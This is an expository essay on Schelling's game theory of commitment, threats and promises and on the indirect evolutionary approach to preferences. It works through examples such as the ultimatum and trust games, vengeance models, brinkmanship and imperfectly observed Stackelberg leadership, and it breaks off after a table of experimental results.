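# Schelling's Theory of Commitment and the Indirect Evolutionary Approach to Preferences

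## Games, credible threats and two kinds of payoff

Schelling's theory of commitment is part of game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which what each person gets depends on what other people do. Its central claim is that a person can gain by giving up a choice in advance. A *commitment* binds a person, before others act, to do something later that they would otherwise not want to do, such as carrying out a threat that hurts them or keeping a burdensome promise. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the idea for threats, promises and bargaining in 1956 and 1960. The indirect evolutionary approach, which the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari began in 1992, applies the same idea to where preferences come from. Researchers using it ask whether anger, guilt or even a distorted view of one's own abilities could have spread through a population because such traits bind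 people much as a contract does.

Revenge is the clearest example. Suppose a herdsman lives in a region with no police, where a thief could drive off his herd in a night. If everyone in the district knows that he will hunt down anyone who steals from him, whatever the consequences, thieves choose other herds and he never has to hunt anyone. But suppose a thief comes anyway and has sold the animals by morning. The hunt would take weeks, might get the herdsman killed and wouldn't recover any animals, so he would do better to stay at home. His known disposition to take revenge therefore benefits him by deterring thieves, even though he loses each time he acts on it.

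The hunt is often worthwhile because it deters other thieves who hear of it, and this accounts for a good deal of retaliation. But people seem to want revenge even when nobody else will ever hear of the theft, which deterrence doesn't explain. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, let people pay to punish someone who would never learn of the punishment. Victims and onlookers both frequently paid, even though such a punishment can't deter anything.

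Herders are a natural example because livestock is valuable and easy to steal. Cao, Enke and colleagues found in *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor* that the descendants of herders put more emphasis on revenge in present-day surveys and in their folklore, and are more often involved in conflicts motivated by retaliation. This pattern across whole peoples doesn't show whether vengefulness left the individual herder better off. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* describes deterrence as the prevention of harmful acts by the threat of retaliation. Its benefit is hard to observe because, when it works, the theft doesn't happen. What people lose by retaliating is much easier to see, and it raises an evolutionary puzzle. Friedman and Singh (2009) point out in *Equilibrium vengeance* that if indulging a taste for vengeance lowers one's material payoff, less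 vengeful people should have displaced the vengeful long ago.

### Nash equilibrium

A game consists of players, their strategies, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan for what a player will do at every point where she might have to move, including points that play may never reach. A *best response* is a strategy that gives her the highest payoff available against the others' strategies, and a *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, described it as a combination that "counters" itself. He also proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one, provided that players may randomise.

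In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) sets out the usual argument for taking equilibria seriously. If everyone believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would want to do something other than what was predicted, so the shared belief would make the prediction false.

An equilibrium can still be bad for everybody in it. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. With Myerson's numbers, one player's payoffs are these:

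| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 30 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 50 | P = 20 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting adds 20 to a player's own payoff and takes 30 from the other's. Both therefore defect, and each gets 20 instead of the 30 each would have got if both had cooperated.

If the payoff from mutual cooperation rises to 50 and the lone defector's falls to 40, the game becomes a *stag hunt*, named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Cooperating is now the best response to a cooperator (50 against 40), while defecting is still the best response to a defector (20 against 0). Without randomising, the game has two equilibria, mutual cooperation and the poorer mutual defection, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one people will reach.

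### The ultimatum game

Nash equilibrium has a weakness that matters a great deal for threats. In the *ultimatum game*, which is played once, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, here 4 euros in whole euros, and a responder accepts or rejects. If she accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If she rejects, both get nothing.

Suppose the responder plans to reject any offer under 2 euros, and the proposer offers her 2. A lower offer would get him nothing, and a higher one would leave him less than the 2 he keeps, so his offer is a best response. The responder can't improve on her 2 by changing her plan either, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But every other division of the 4 euros is also the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. If she plans to reject anything less than the full 4, for example, the proposer gets nothing whatever he does, so offering her all 4 is a best response.

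The problem lies in her plan for offers the proposer never makes. If the proposer did offer 1, she would have to choose between 1 and nothing, and a player who cares only about money would take the 1, so her threat to refuse it is empty. Mäler's *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, which Nash shared with Reinhard Selten and John Harsanyi, uses "empty" for threats and promises that it is not in a player's interest to carry out when the time comes.

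Selten's 1965 remedy was to require best responses in every *subgame*, meaning all that remains of a game from some point onward. Myerson traces this step to *The Strategy of Conflict*, the 1960 book in which Schelling examined how people bind themselves to threats and promises. Selten had published work on those questions in 1964.

A combination of strategies that passes this test is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*. Every player plays their best strategy from every point of the game onward, so nobody believes an empty threat. *Backward induction* finds such an equilibrium by starting at the last move, working out what the player will do there, and then stepping back to the previous player, who foresees that choice.

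The responder moves last. When there are 4 euros to divide, she accepts 1, 2, 3 or 4, because each is better than nothing, and she is indifferent at an offer of 0. If she would accept 0, the proposer offers 0 and keeps everything. If she would reject 0, he offers 1 and keeps 3. Letting her randomise at 0 adds further equilibria, but she gets at most 1 in each of them.

Now suppose something binds her to reject any offer below 2, and the proposer knows it. He would get nothing by offering 1 and keep 2 by offering 2, so he offers 2. She has at least doubled her money by making one of her own later choices impossible. The binding would cost her a euro if he offered 1, but he has no reason to do so.

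The commitment helps the responder only if the proposer knows about it. If he takes her for an ordinary responder and offers 1, she rejects it and gets 0, which is worse than if she had never bound herself. She can also get more than an equal split. If he knows she is bound to reject anything below 3, he offers 3, since he still prefers 1 to nothing. Every accepted offer divides the same total of 4, so he loses whatever she gains from a higher offer.

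### The trust game

A promise, unlike this threat, can make both players better off. In the *trust game*, one player (the trustor) has 3 euros and can keep them or send them all to another (the trustee), who receives 6 euros. The trustee then returns 0, 2, 4 or 6 euros and keeps the rest.

Backward induction takes two steps here. A trustee who cares only about money and has 6 euros returns nothing. The trustor foresees this, keeps the 3 euros and leaves the trustee with none, although sending the money would have doubled it.

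Suppose instead that the trustee is bound to return 4, and the trustor knows it. The trustor now gets 4 by sending the money and 3 by keeping it, so the trustor sends it and the trustee ends with 2. Of the amounts the trustee could be bound to return, only 4 leaves both better off than if the trustor had kept the money. A trustee bound to return only 2 would receive nothing, because the trustor would do better by keeping the 3. A trustee bound to return all 6 would receive the money but have none left after returning it.

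After receiving the money, the trustee still has to choose between keeping 2 euros and keeping 6, so honesty costs 4 euros. But a trustee who could visibly escape the promise would never have received the money. The herdsman faces the same problem with revenge, except that he has to resist the temptation to let the matter drop.

### Fitness and preferences

So far a payoff has meant euros, and each player has wanted as many as possible. But "payoff" can mean two things. *Fitness*, or material payoff, determines whether a type of person becomes more common, through offspring or imitation. *Subjective preferences* are what a player tries to maximise when choosing. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, writes w(x, y) for the fitness of someone who plays x against an opponent playing y, and u(x, y) for a number describing how much that person likes the outcome. A fitness-maximiser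 is the special case in which u and w are the same function. Economists use u to record how a person ranks outcomes, without supposing that the person has the number in mind.

Keeping u and w separate changes what backward induction predicts. A responder who would rather get nothing than accept an insulting 1 out of 4 will reject that offer. This preference makes her threat credible without a contract or outside enforcement. If the proposer knows her preferences, the subgame-perfect outcome under them is an offer of 2. Rejecting 1 would still leave her worse off in euros.

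Friedman and Singh's model of vengeance makes the separation exact. In their version of the trust game, the first player can stay out, which gives both players 0, or trust the second, who can then cooperate (1 each) or cheat (−1 for the first player, 2 for himself). With selfish players he would cheat, so she stays out. Now give her the power to harm a cheater by an amount h, at a cost to herself of c for each unit of harm. A selfish person never uses it. A vengeful person takes satisfaction in the harm, which the model writes as v ln h, where v is the strength of her temper. After being cheated, she chooses h to maximise

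$$-1 - ch + v \ln h.$$

Her best choice is h = v/c, and inflicting that much harm costs her exactly v. The cheater is left with 2 − v/c, which is less than the 1 he would get by cooperating when v > c. If he knows her temper is that strong, he cooperates, she trusts him, and each of them gets 1 instead of 0.

If each unit of harm she inflicts lowers her own payoff by 0.5 and her temper is 0.6, she will inflict 1.2 units on a cheater, leaving him with 0.8, less than he would have got by cooperating. If he cheats her anyway, through carelessness or because he misjudged her, her w is −1.6, where a placid person's would be −1, because the satisfaction of getting even counts only in u.

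### Evolutionary stability

Whether such a temper could last is a question about fitness in a population, and the standard test for it asks whether rare newcomers can get a foothold. Take a large population whose members meet in random pairs. Nearly everyone plays x, and a small share ε plays something else, y. The strategy x is *evolutionarily stable* if, for every alternative y and every small enough ε,

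$$(1-\varepsilon)\,w(x,x) + \varepsilon\,w(x,y) > (1-\varepsilon)\,w(y,x) + \varepsilon\,w(y,y).$$

The left side is the average fitness of the residents, and the right side is that of the newcomers. Both groups mostly meet residents and occasionally meet newcomers. When ε is tiny, the first term on each side dominates, so residents resist the newcomers if w(x, x) > w(y, x) and fail to if w(x, x) < w(y, x). If the two are equal, residents resist only if they do better against newcomers than newcomers do against each other, that is, if w(x, y) > w(y, y). A stable strategy is therefore always a best response to itself, so everyone playing it is a Nash equilibrium in fitness. Defection is stable in the prisoner's dilemma because P > S. In the stag hunt, universal cooperation and universal defection are both stable.

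Alger's example of fishing in a shared lake shows how stable and good can come apart when effort varies by degrees. A person who puts in effort x while a neighbour puts in y has fitness

$$w(x,y) = \left(10 - \tfrac{y}{2}\right)x - x^2.$$

Each unit of effort brings in 10 minus half the neighbour's effort, because the neighbour has already caught some of the fish. The x² is subtracted for the work of fishing. The best response to y is 5 − y/4, and the only effort that is a best response to itself is 4. Everyone then earns 16, and a newcomer who tries 3 or 5 earns 15. If everyone fished at 3, each would earn 16.5, but a newcomer fishing at 4 among them would earn 18, so the restraint wouldn't last.

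Fishing is a game of *strategic substitutes*, in which more effort by one player lowers the other's return to effort. Rowing a boat together is a game of *strategic complements*, in which more effort by one player raises the other's return. The two kinds of game differ in the sign of the cross-derivative ∂²w/∂x∂y, which is −½ in the lake. Changing the minus sign in front of y/2 to a plus makes the formula suitable for the boat. The best response then becomes 5 + y/4, and the stable effort rises to 6⅔.

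The sign determines whether a commitment helps or harms the other person. If one fisherman is publicly bound to an effort of 4.5, more than he would choose freely, his neighbour cuts back from 4 to about 3.9. The bound man's fitness rises from 16 to 16.03, and his neighbour's falls to about 15. If one rower is bound to an effort of 7, her partner pulls slightly harder. The bound rower's fitness rises from 44.4 to 44.6, and her partner's rises to 45.6.

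## Schelling's account of how binding oneself changes what others do

A fisherman who sees his neighbour publicly bound to an effort of 4.5 has one best reply, but two people haggling over a price have no such commitment to respond to. Schelling arrived at his theory by asking how they ever settle. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to the only interested buyer, and the seller would rather keep it than take less than $16,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. At $18,000, the seller knows that the buyer would have gone to $19,000, and the buyer knows that the seller would have come down to $17,000. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that at every price in the range at least one of them would have conceded more, and the other knows it. Each gives way only if he expects the other not to, so their valuations alone do not determine a price.

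Economists already knew this puzzle as bilateral monopoly, one seller facing one buyer. Their main result, Fontaine (2024) notes in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, was that the outcome is indeterminate. In 1950 Nash had proposed a mathematical solution for two highly rational bargainers who know each other's positions perfectly, but it left out the manoeuvring that comes before an agreement. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that the idea of commitment came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself. Before he could write it up, he joined the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to post-war Europe, and spent five years in aid and military negotiations, where he watched this manoeuvring.

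In Schelling's account, one side settles a price by giving up its freedom to retreat. It must do this voluntarily and irreversibly, and the other side must see it.

### The house sale

The buyer wants the seller to believe that he won't pay more than $16,000. Anyone can make that claim, so the seller has little reason to believe it. Schelling suggests making it true. The buyer could move his business out of the neighbourhood so that the house is worth only $16,000 to him, but then he would gain nothing by buying it at that price. Instead, he makes a recorded and enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $16,000 he owes nothing on the bet and comes out $4,000 ahead. At $17,000 he would spend $22,000 on a house worth $20,000 to him, so he would refuse, and the seller must either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

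If the forfeit were only $3,000, the buyer would still gain by paying $16,500 and losing the bet, since the total of $19,500 is less than the house is worth to him. The seller could therefore hold out for a price just under $17,000. A forfeit of $4,000 or more removes that possibility.

Schelling noticed a weakness in the bet. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. The third party has reason to accept, because otherwise the seller will sell at $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. Since a forfeit only moves money from one person to another, the people involved can agree to cancel it and go back to haggling if they can all meet. To prevent this, the buyer could place bets with many people who would be hard to track down, or with a firm whose business depends on never renegotiating.

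Sellers can use the tactic too. If the seller has bound himself to $19,000 in the meantime, there is no sale.

### Commitments, threats and promises

The bet is an example of what Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, called a *strategic move*, an act that changes another person's choice by changing what that person expects one to do. He reduced all such moves to one operation, in which a player visibly and irreversibly lowers some of her own payoffs and so changes which of her options she would later prefer.

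In the tables below, Column chooses left or right, and Row sees his choice before she chooses top or bottom. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's. In the first three tables, the middle row shows the top row's payoffs with the bond in place.

An unconditional commitment fixes what Row will do whatever Column does:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 5 | 1, 0 |
| Top, with a penalty of 5 | −3, 5 | −4, 0 |
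| Bottom | 0, 1 | 5, 2 |

Without the penalty, Row answers left with top and right with bottom. Column therefore gets 5 from going left and 2 from going right, so he goes left and Row gets 2. With the penalty in place, Row chooses bottom in either case. Column now gets 1 from going left and 2 from going right, so he goes right and Row gets 5. Any penalty above 2 would have the same effect, and Row never pays it.

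A threat fixes a reaction. Schelling used letters for the two losses in the bottom right cell of his example, and here they are 8 for Row and 4 for Column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Top, with a penalty of 10 after right | 1, 0 | −10, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | −8, −4 |

Without the penalty, Row would respond to right with top, because 0 is better than −8. Column knows this and goes right. With the penalty, Row would respond to right with bottom, so Column goes left and Row gets 1. An unconditional commitment to bottom wouldn't help her, because Column would go left but she would still get only 0.

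Row would lose twice as much as Column if she carried out this threat, yet it works. Schelling rejected Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's claim, in their 1957 textbook on game theory, that a plausible threat must hurt the target more than the person making it. As long as Column believes Row is bound, he only has to compare his own payoffs, 0 and −4, and her loss doesn't affect his choice. Schelling also distinguished threats from what he called *warnings*. Telling a trespasser that one will shoot is a threat, but telling him that one will call the police is a warning, because one would want to call them anyway and needs no bond.

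A promise removes a temptation to exploit the other player:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Top, with a penalty of 2 after right | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The trust game has the same difficulty. If Column went right, an unbound Row would take 2 and leave him with −1, so he goes left and both get nothing. The penalty makes bottom her better reply, so he goes right and each gets 1.

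Promises and threats also have to be commitments to different people. The person who receives a promise can safely have the power to release the other from it, since he wants it kept, but the target of a threat would release the threatener at once. Schelling's 1956 essay therefore describes a promise as a commitment to the other party in the bargain, and a threat as a commitment to some third party, real or fictitious. Companies accept the "right" to be sued so that they can make binding promises to lenders. A lawsuit is unwelcome, but nobody would lend to a company that couldn't be taken to court.

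Some situations call for a threat and a promise together:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

If Row doesn't bind herself, Column goes left and gets 5, and Row gets 2. Suppose Row threatens to answer left with bottom. Column would then get only 1 on the left, but he would get 0 on the right, because Row would still take her 5. He stays on the left, and Row has to carry out the threat and gets 1. A promise to answer right with top also fails on its own, because Column would get 4 on the right but can still get 5 on the left. If Row makes both the threat and the promise, Column gets 1 on the left and 4 on the right, so he goes right and each of them gets 4. Schelling's practical example is a government hunting for spies or conspirators. It can't make them come forward by threatening relentless pursuit unless it also promises immunity to those who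 do.

A threat hurts its maker if it fails, whereas a promise does so if it works. Row suffers the −8 only if her threat fails. If her promise works, she has to pass up a payoff of 2 and take 1, but if Column ignores it and goes left, she gives up nothing. A promise larger than necessary therefore wastes money, while an oversized threat wastes nothing if it is certain to work and the other side believes it. Schelling compares threatening someone with a grenade and with tear gas. If either would secure compliance, the grenade's greater harm makes no difference.

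All three moves need a bond, a way of making it known and someone able to understand it. Schelling shows how each can fail with the case of twenty men held up by a single robber with six bullets. They can overpower him if they will accept six deaths. They can defeat him with no deaths if they can visibly commit themselves both to rushing him and to sparing his life once they have him. If he speaks only a foreign language, they can't tell him about either commitment. If he can show that he would never believe their promise, their threat fails, since he would have no reason to surrender. They may be unable to form the commitment at all if he announces that he will shoot any two who talk to each other, or that whoever moves first gets shot first.

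Talk alone is seldom enough to make a commitment known. A person can say over the telephone that she has a loaded gun, but she can't show it. Similarly, small children are hard to threaten because they may be crying too loudly to hear.

### Ways of becoming bound

Forfeits work for governments as well as for house buyers. Article 26 of Japan's peace treaty gave the United States certain claims if Japan later made more generous territorial concessions to any other country. In 1956, with the Soviet Union reportedly pressing Japan for territory, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, described the article at a press conference. Schelling thought Dulles was strengthening Japan's bargaining position by publicizing the claims that a concession would trigger. The device worked only if people believed that the United States would use the clause against its own ally.

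A bargainer can also send an agent with limited instructions. The house buyer might be acting for a board of directors who have authorised $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. American officials negotiating tariffs are in a similar position when Congress has fixed their terms by law and clearly won't reconvene in time to change them. If the officials were free to make the best deal available, their partners would expect them to give way rather than let the talks collapse. The agent may also have its own interests. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than the driver it insures, because it has to protect its reputation for later accident claims.

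Public pledges commit negotiators by making them answerable to their own supporters. A union that wants $2 an hour and expects an offer of $1.60 may spend the weeks before the talks persuading its members that the firm can afford $2, and even that only incompetent negotiators would settle for less. By the time talks begin, the officials would lose their posts if they accepted $1.80, and the management knows it. This works only if the supporters can see both the demand and the final settlement. An employer with no supporters to whom it can make a similar pledge may therefore insist on secret talks, or try to add fringe benefits that nobody can convert into an hourly wage.

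Reputation is a broader version of the same bond. A union that bargains with many firms can say that a concession to one would have to go to all of them, but a firm with one plant and one union can't use that argument. When two parties will bargain again, either can stake its reputation with the other.

Myerson shows what that last kind of bond needs, using the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt whose payoffs appear above. If two people play the prisoner's dilemma twice, neither can credibly promise to reward cooperation in the first round by cooperating in the second, because defecting always gives a higher payoff in the last round. They can make the promise if the second game is the stag hunt, where they both cooperate if both cooperated before and both defect otherwise. The reward and the punishment are credible because each is an equilibrium of the stag hunt. Someone who defects in the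 first round gains 20 (50 instead of 30) but loses 30 in the second (20 instead of 50), so cooperating is better for a player who values a payoff in the next round at more than two-thirds of the same payoff now.

The arrangement is weak because, after a defection, both players would do better to ignore it and hunt the stag. Schelling had seen this problem in any threat that fails to deter. The threat no longer serves a purpose and both sides want to cancel it, but doing so would damage the reputation that backed it.

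An appeal to principle helps a negotiator commit to a number that would otherwise look arbitrary. It is hard to sound immovable about a wage of $2.07½ when $2.02¼ would do nearly as well. But if the figure comes from a cost-of-living formula, conceding a few cents means abandoning the formula and every later claim that rests on it. An opponent can weaken this kind of commitment by showing that the formula permits a lower figure, which also gives the negotiator a respectable excuse to concede.

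Either party can benefit from cutting communication. When a couple argue by telephone about where to have dinner, whoever names a restaurant and hangs up wins. Potential victims can use the same tactic, since a kidnapper who can't reach the family can't collect a ransom, but it works only if they become unreachable before the other side has bound itself. The secret ballot applies the principle to a whole electorate. Voters can't prove how they voted, so nobody can profitably bribe or intimidate them.

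Splitting a threat into small steps makes it easier to believe. If a donor government threatens to end all aid over a misuse of funds, the recipient may well doubt it, because ending the aid would badly hurt the donor too. If the donor instead cuts the aid a little for each small misuse, it has less to lose each time, and the early cuts show that more will follow. Promises can be divided in the same way. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives first risks a million, but if they alternate small contributions, neither ever risks more than one of them. This fails if both know which contribution is the last, because the person who owes it then has no reason to pay, unless something further depends on it, as the stag hunt does in Myerson's game.

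The target of a threat can also divide its actions into steps. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, imagines the Soviet Union sending advisers to East Germany, then tanks to train the army there, then a division to calm some border incidents, and finally closing the road to West Berlin. The United States has threatened war over an invasion, but no single step is plainly the start of one.

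A person can also make retreat physically impossible. Schelling borrowed the idea of the "last clear chance" from accident law, which asks who was last able to prevent a collision. A driver who speeds up until he can't stop has left that chance to the other driver. In May 1957 striking Japanese railway workers sat down on the tracks at more than 300 stations and halted 192 trains. Schelling proposed that the engineer set the throttle to a crawl, climb down in full view, walk through the station and get back on when the train catches up with him. Once he has left the cab, only the strikers can prevent their deaths. They could counter this by locking themselves to the rails and throwing away the key, but he must learn of it before he climbs down.

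### The threat that leaves something to chance

Row lost nothing by making the threat in the table above because it was certain to work. Suppose instead that it fails with probability P, whatever she does. Column may not have heard it, he may already have bound himself to go right, or she may have misjudged what he wants. If P is 0.2, a firm threat gives her 1 four times in five and −8 once in five, an average of −0.8, while making no threat would give her 0.

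Schelling's answer was to threaten a risk. Row binds herself to a lottery that will pick bottom with probability π if Column goes right, and top otherwise. Write X for Column's loss in the bottom right cell and Y for Row's. If Column goes right, he can expect (1 − π) − πX. He prefers to go left, where he gets 0, if that sum is negative, so π has to be greater than 1/(1 + X). Row's own expectation is

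$$(1-P) - P\pi Y,$$

which is better than nothing only if π is less than (1 − P)/(PY). A threat that is both effective and bearable therefore needs

$$\frac{1}{1+X} < \pi < \frac{1-P}{PY}.$$

With X = 4, Y = 8 and P = 0.2, the risk has to lie between 0.2 and 0.5. At a risk of 0.25, Column would expect −0.25 from going right, so Column chooses left unless one of the accidental failures occurs, and Row expects 0.4. Row does best with a risk just above 0.2, which gives her an expected payoff close to 0.48. If the chance of failure doubled to 0.4, the upper limit would fall below 0.19, less than the lower limit of 0.2, and no lottery would be worth setting up.

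The calculation assumes that P stays the same whatever the size of the threat. Schelling acknowledged that this was a special assumption, which suits a population of burglars in which some steal for money and the rest steal for fun and fear nothing. If burglars differ by degrees in the punishment needed to deter them, a smaller risk deters fewer of them, and Row has to weigh that against what she saves when the threat fails.

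Some threats can also cause the threatened harm by accident. A driver whose hitchhiker has pulled a gun might floor the accelerator and refuse to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. He has to start driving dangerously before the hitchhiker has any reason to believe him, so both face some danger even if the hitchhiker obeys at once. Suppose the chance of such an accident is a fixed fraction a of π. Row then gains only if π is below 1/(a(1 + Y)). If a is one quarter and Y is still 8, she has to keep π below about 0.44.

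Row must not control the lottery's outcome. If she says she might choose bottom but can still decide when the time comes, Column will expect her to choose top. Schelling thought that in war the uncertainty comes from false alarms, misread intentions, subordinates acting on their own, and governments that can't predict their own decisions in a crisis. Even a small war between great powers brings some danger of a general war that neither side wants. On this view, a country might fight a limited war it didn't expect to win, to expose its opponent to that danger until the opponent withdraws. Schelling defined *brinkmanship* as deliberately creating a shared risk that one doesn't fully control, and compared it to standing roped to one's adversary on a slope that gets steeper towards a chasm.

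The same method suits threats meant to make someone act, which Schelling called "compellent". A man in a rowing boat will not be believed if he tells his companion to row or he will drown them both. But if he starts rocking the boat, his companion has a reason to row now, because the danger lasts until the companion rows.

Schelling offered one historical example, the 1958 landing of American troops in Lebanon, which he believed succeeded because it was risky. That opinion is hard to test, since nobody knows what the other side would have done if the landing had carried no wider danger.

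### What later theory made of the idea

Schelling described the power to commit oneself as equivalent to having the first move. Economists already had a model of that advantage in markets. It is now called *Stackelberg leadership*, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German economist who in 1934 analysed firms that choose their output before a rival does. The shared lake gives a small example. If one fisherman can fix his effort x first, his neighbour's best reply is 5 − x/4, and the leader's fitness becomes

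$$7.5x - \tfrac{7}{8}x^2.$$

The leader's payoff is highest at an effort of about 4.29, where he gets 16.07 and his neighbour gets about 15.4. When neither could commit, both got 16. Once the neighbour has settled on an effort of 3.93, the leader would do slightly better by dropping back to 4.02, so moving first helps him only because he can't change his mind.

Selten's subgame perfection turned the same reasoning into a general test. An otherwise empty threat passes if a commitment has changed the payoffs, or removed an option, at the point where the threat would have to be carried out. Slantchev applies the test to a crisis between two states that each choose to escalate or back down. If both escalate, each gets −5. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other −1, and if neither does, both get 0. In the mixed equilibrium, each escalates with probability one fifth and expects −0.2. If one state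 can first burn its bridges, so that it can only escalate, its rival will back down because −1 is better than −5, and the first state will get 1. Burning its bridges is therefore the subgame-perfect choice when the alternative is the mixed equilibrium. The game without burning also has two equilibria in which one particular state always backs down, and burning its bridges gives the first state at least as much as either of them.

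Schelling did something similar in 1960 for the first of the tables above. He treated committing oneself as an extra choice and listed every complete plan the players could have, twelve for Row and eight for Column. He then struck out the plans that did no better than others, until only the winning commitment remained for Row. But he warned that such a list obscures what matters most, namely who moves when, who can be bound and who can be told. The lists can also become enormous. For a game with three options for each player and two added rounds of possible commitments, he counted more than a googol (10^100) columns.

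Myerson thinks Schelling's emphasis on timing and information changed the course of game theory. In the 1950s most theorists followed John von Neumann, who had shown how to collapse any game into a single simultaneous choice of strategies. They often then asked only what each group of players could guarantee itself. Both steps remove questions about credibility. Schelling's examples couldn't be understood that way, and Myerson credits them with helping to return theorists to studying games that unfold move by move. Selten and Harsanyi wrote in 1988 that Schelling was the first to point out how much depends on whether players can make firm commitments.

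Myerson also points out that adversaries have to know a country's deterrent strategy in enough detail to judge whether it has kept to it, because what binds the country is the prospect that they will change their behaviour if it doesn't. In 416 BC the people of Melos, an island settled by Dorian Greeks, urged Athens to regard itself as committed only to ruling islands settled by Ionians. Athens feared that its subjects believed it was committed to ruling every island and would revolt if it spared one, so it destroyed Melos at considerable expense.

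### Obstinacy, revenge and irrationality as bonds

Most of these bonds are external arrangements, but both of Schelling's works also mention bonds of temperament. Early in the 1956 essay, Schelling remarks that a sophisticated negotiator may have trouble seeming as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. Someone who says he will stab himself on the doorstep unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. On threats, Schelling suggests that a person might feign a desire for revenge strong enough to outweigh the harm to himself, an option probably most available to "the truly revengeful". Obstinacy also helps the target of a threat, because nobody gains by threatening someone who won't listen. Schelling thought real ignorance or stubbornness may work better here than pretence because it is more convincing, but both sides lose if the threatener commits himself anyway.

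Schelling argued in 1960 that it can be rational to wish oneself less rational. He had heard that patients in mental hospitals often seem to cultivate attitudes, deliberately or by instinct, that make them harder to discipline and better at coercing others. He also suggested that a rational player might choose irrational partners or agents, such as sadists to guard prisoners.

Schelling took such temperaments as given and asked what they do for the people who have them. This leaves his remarks open to an objection that Myerson raises about preferences in general. Economists usually assume fixed and selfish preferences because a theorist who can choose people's preferences can explain anything, and could even "solve" poverty by supposing that poor people learn to love it. Similarly, a theorist can make any threat credible by assuming a taste for revenge, so the explanation is only as good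 as the reason for thinking that people have that taste.

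## When deliberate commitments fail

Schelling's bargainers gain from a commitment when the other side sees it, expects it to hold and hasn't made a commitment of its own. Later theorists relaxed these conditions one at a time, and in some of their models a very small change eliminates the whole advantage.

### A first move seen imperfectly

Stackelberg's leader profits because his rival sees how much he has produced and cuts back. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens if the rival sees it with a small chance of error. The payoffs in his example, which Turocy (2016) reproduces in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, fit two firms choosing their output. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's:

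| | Follower produces little | Follower produces a normal amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces a lot | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader produces a normal amount | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, the leader does better with normal output whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply is also normal output, so each gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's choice before making her own, she cuts back when he produces a lot and keeps to normal output when he doesn't. The leader therefore produces a lot and gets 5.

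Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is right 99 times in 100, and both players expect the leader to produce a lot. If the report is "normal", she will conclude that it is wrong, since she is already sure what he did, and she will cut back anyway. But if she ignores the report, he does better by producing a normal amount and collecting 6, so he would not produce a lot after all. In the only equilibrium where neither player randomises, both produce normal amounts, the follower disregards the report, and each gets 4. The same is true if the report is wrong only once in a million times.

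Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on leaving out randomised strategies. Write ε for the chance of an error. In the equilibrium they favour, the leader produces a lot with probability 1 − ε. The follower always cuts back after a report of "a lot", and after a report of "normal" she cuts back with probability

$$\frac{1-4\varepsilon}{2-4\varepsilon}.$$

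With ε at 0.01, the leader produces a lot 99% of the time, and the follower cuts back after 49% of the "normal" reports. The leader produces a normal amount as often as the report is wrong, one time in a hundred, so a report of "normal" is as likely to be true as false. Since the follower does equally well whichever way she responds to it, she can respond with normal output about half the time, just often enough to cancel the leader's gain from secretly producing less. He expects 4.99, almost as much as with perfect observation. Turocy calculates that this kind of equilibrium persists until the report is wrong more than a quarter of the time.

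There is also a third equilibrium, in which the leader almost never commits, so the dispute is about which of the three equilibria people would reach. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the one near full commitment. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, asked where populations would end up if successful strategies spread. Under the standard replicator dynamic, in which a strategy grows in proportion to how far it beats the average, a population near the commitment equilibrium circles it without settling, while one near the no-commitment equilibrium converges on it. In finite populations of more than 1/ε players (100 at 1% error), where people imitate or improve and occasionally make random changes, the no-commitment outcome prevails in the long run. Only one of the processes they studied, in which people continually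 switch to the best reply to current play, always led to commitment.

Leaders have done better in laboratory play. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had 120 economics students in Berlin play a game with the same structure. The leader wrote his choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope, and drew a numbered chip that determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower chose a response before opening the envelope. Each student played five rounds, always against someone new. Another 22 students played ten rounds with the least reliable reports.

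| Accuracy of the report | Leaders | Committed in first round | Committed in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| 99% | 20 | 13 | 19 |
| 90% | 20 | 7 | 14 |
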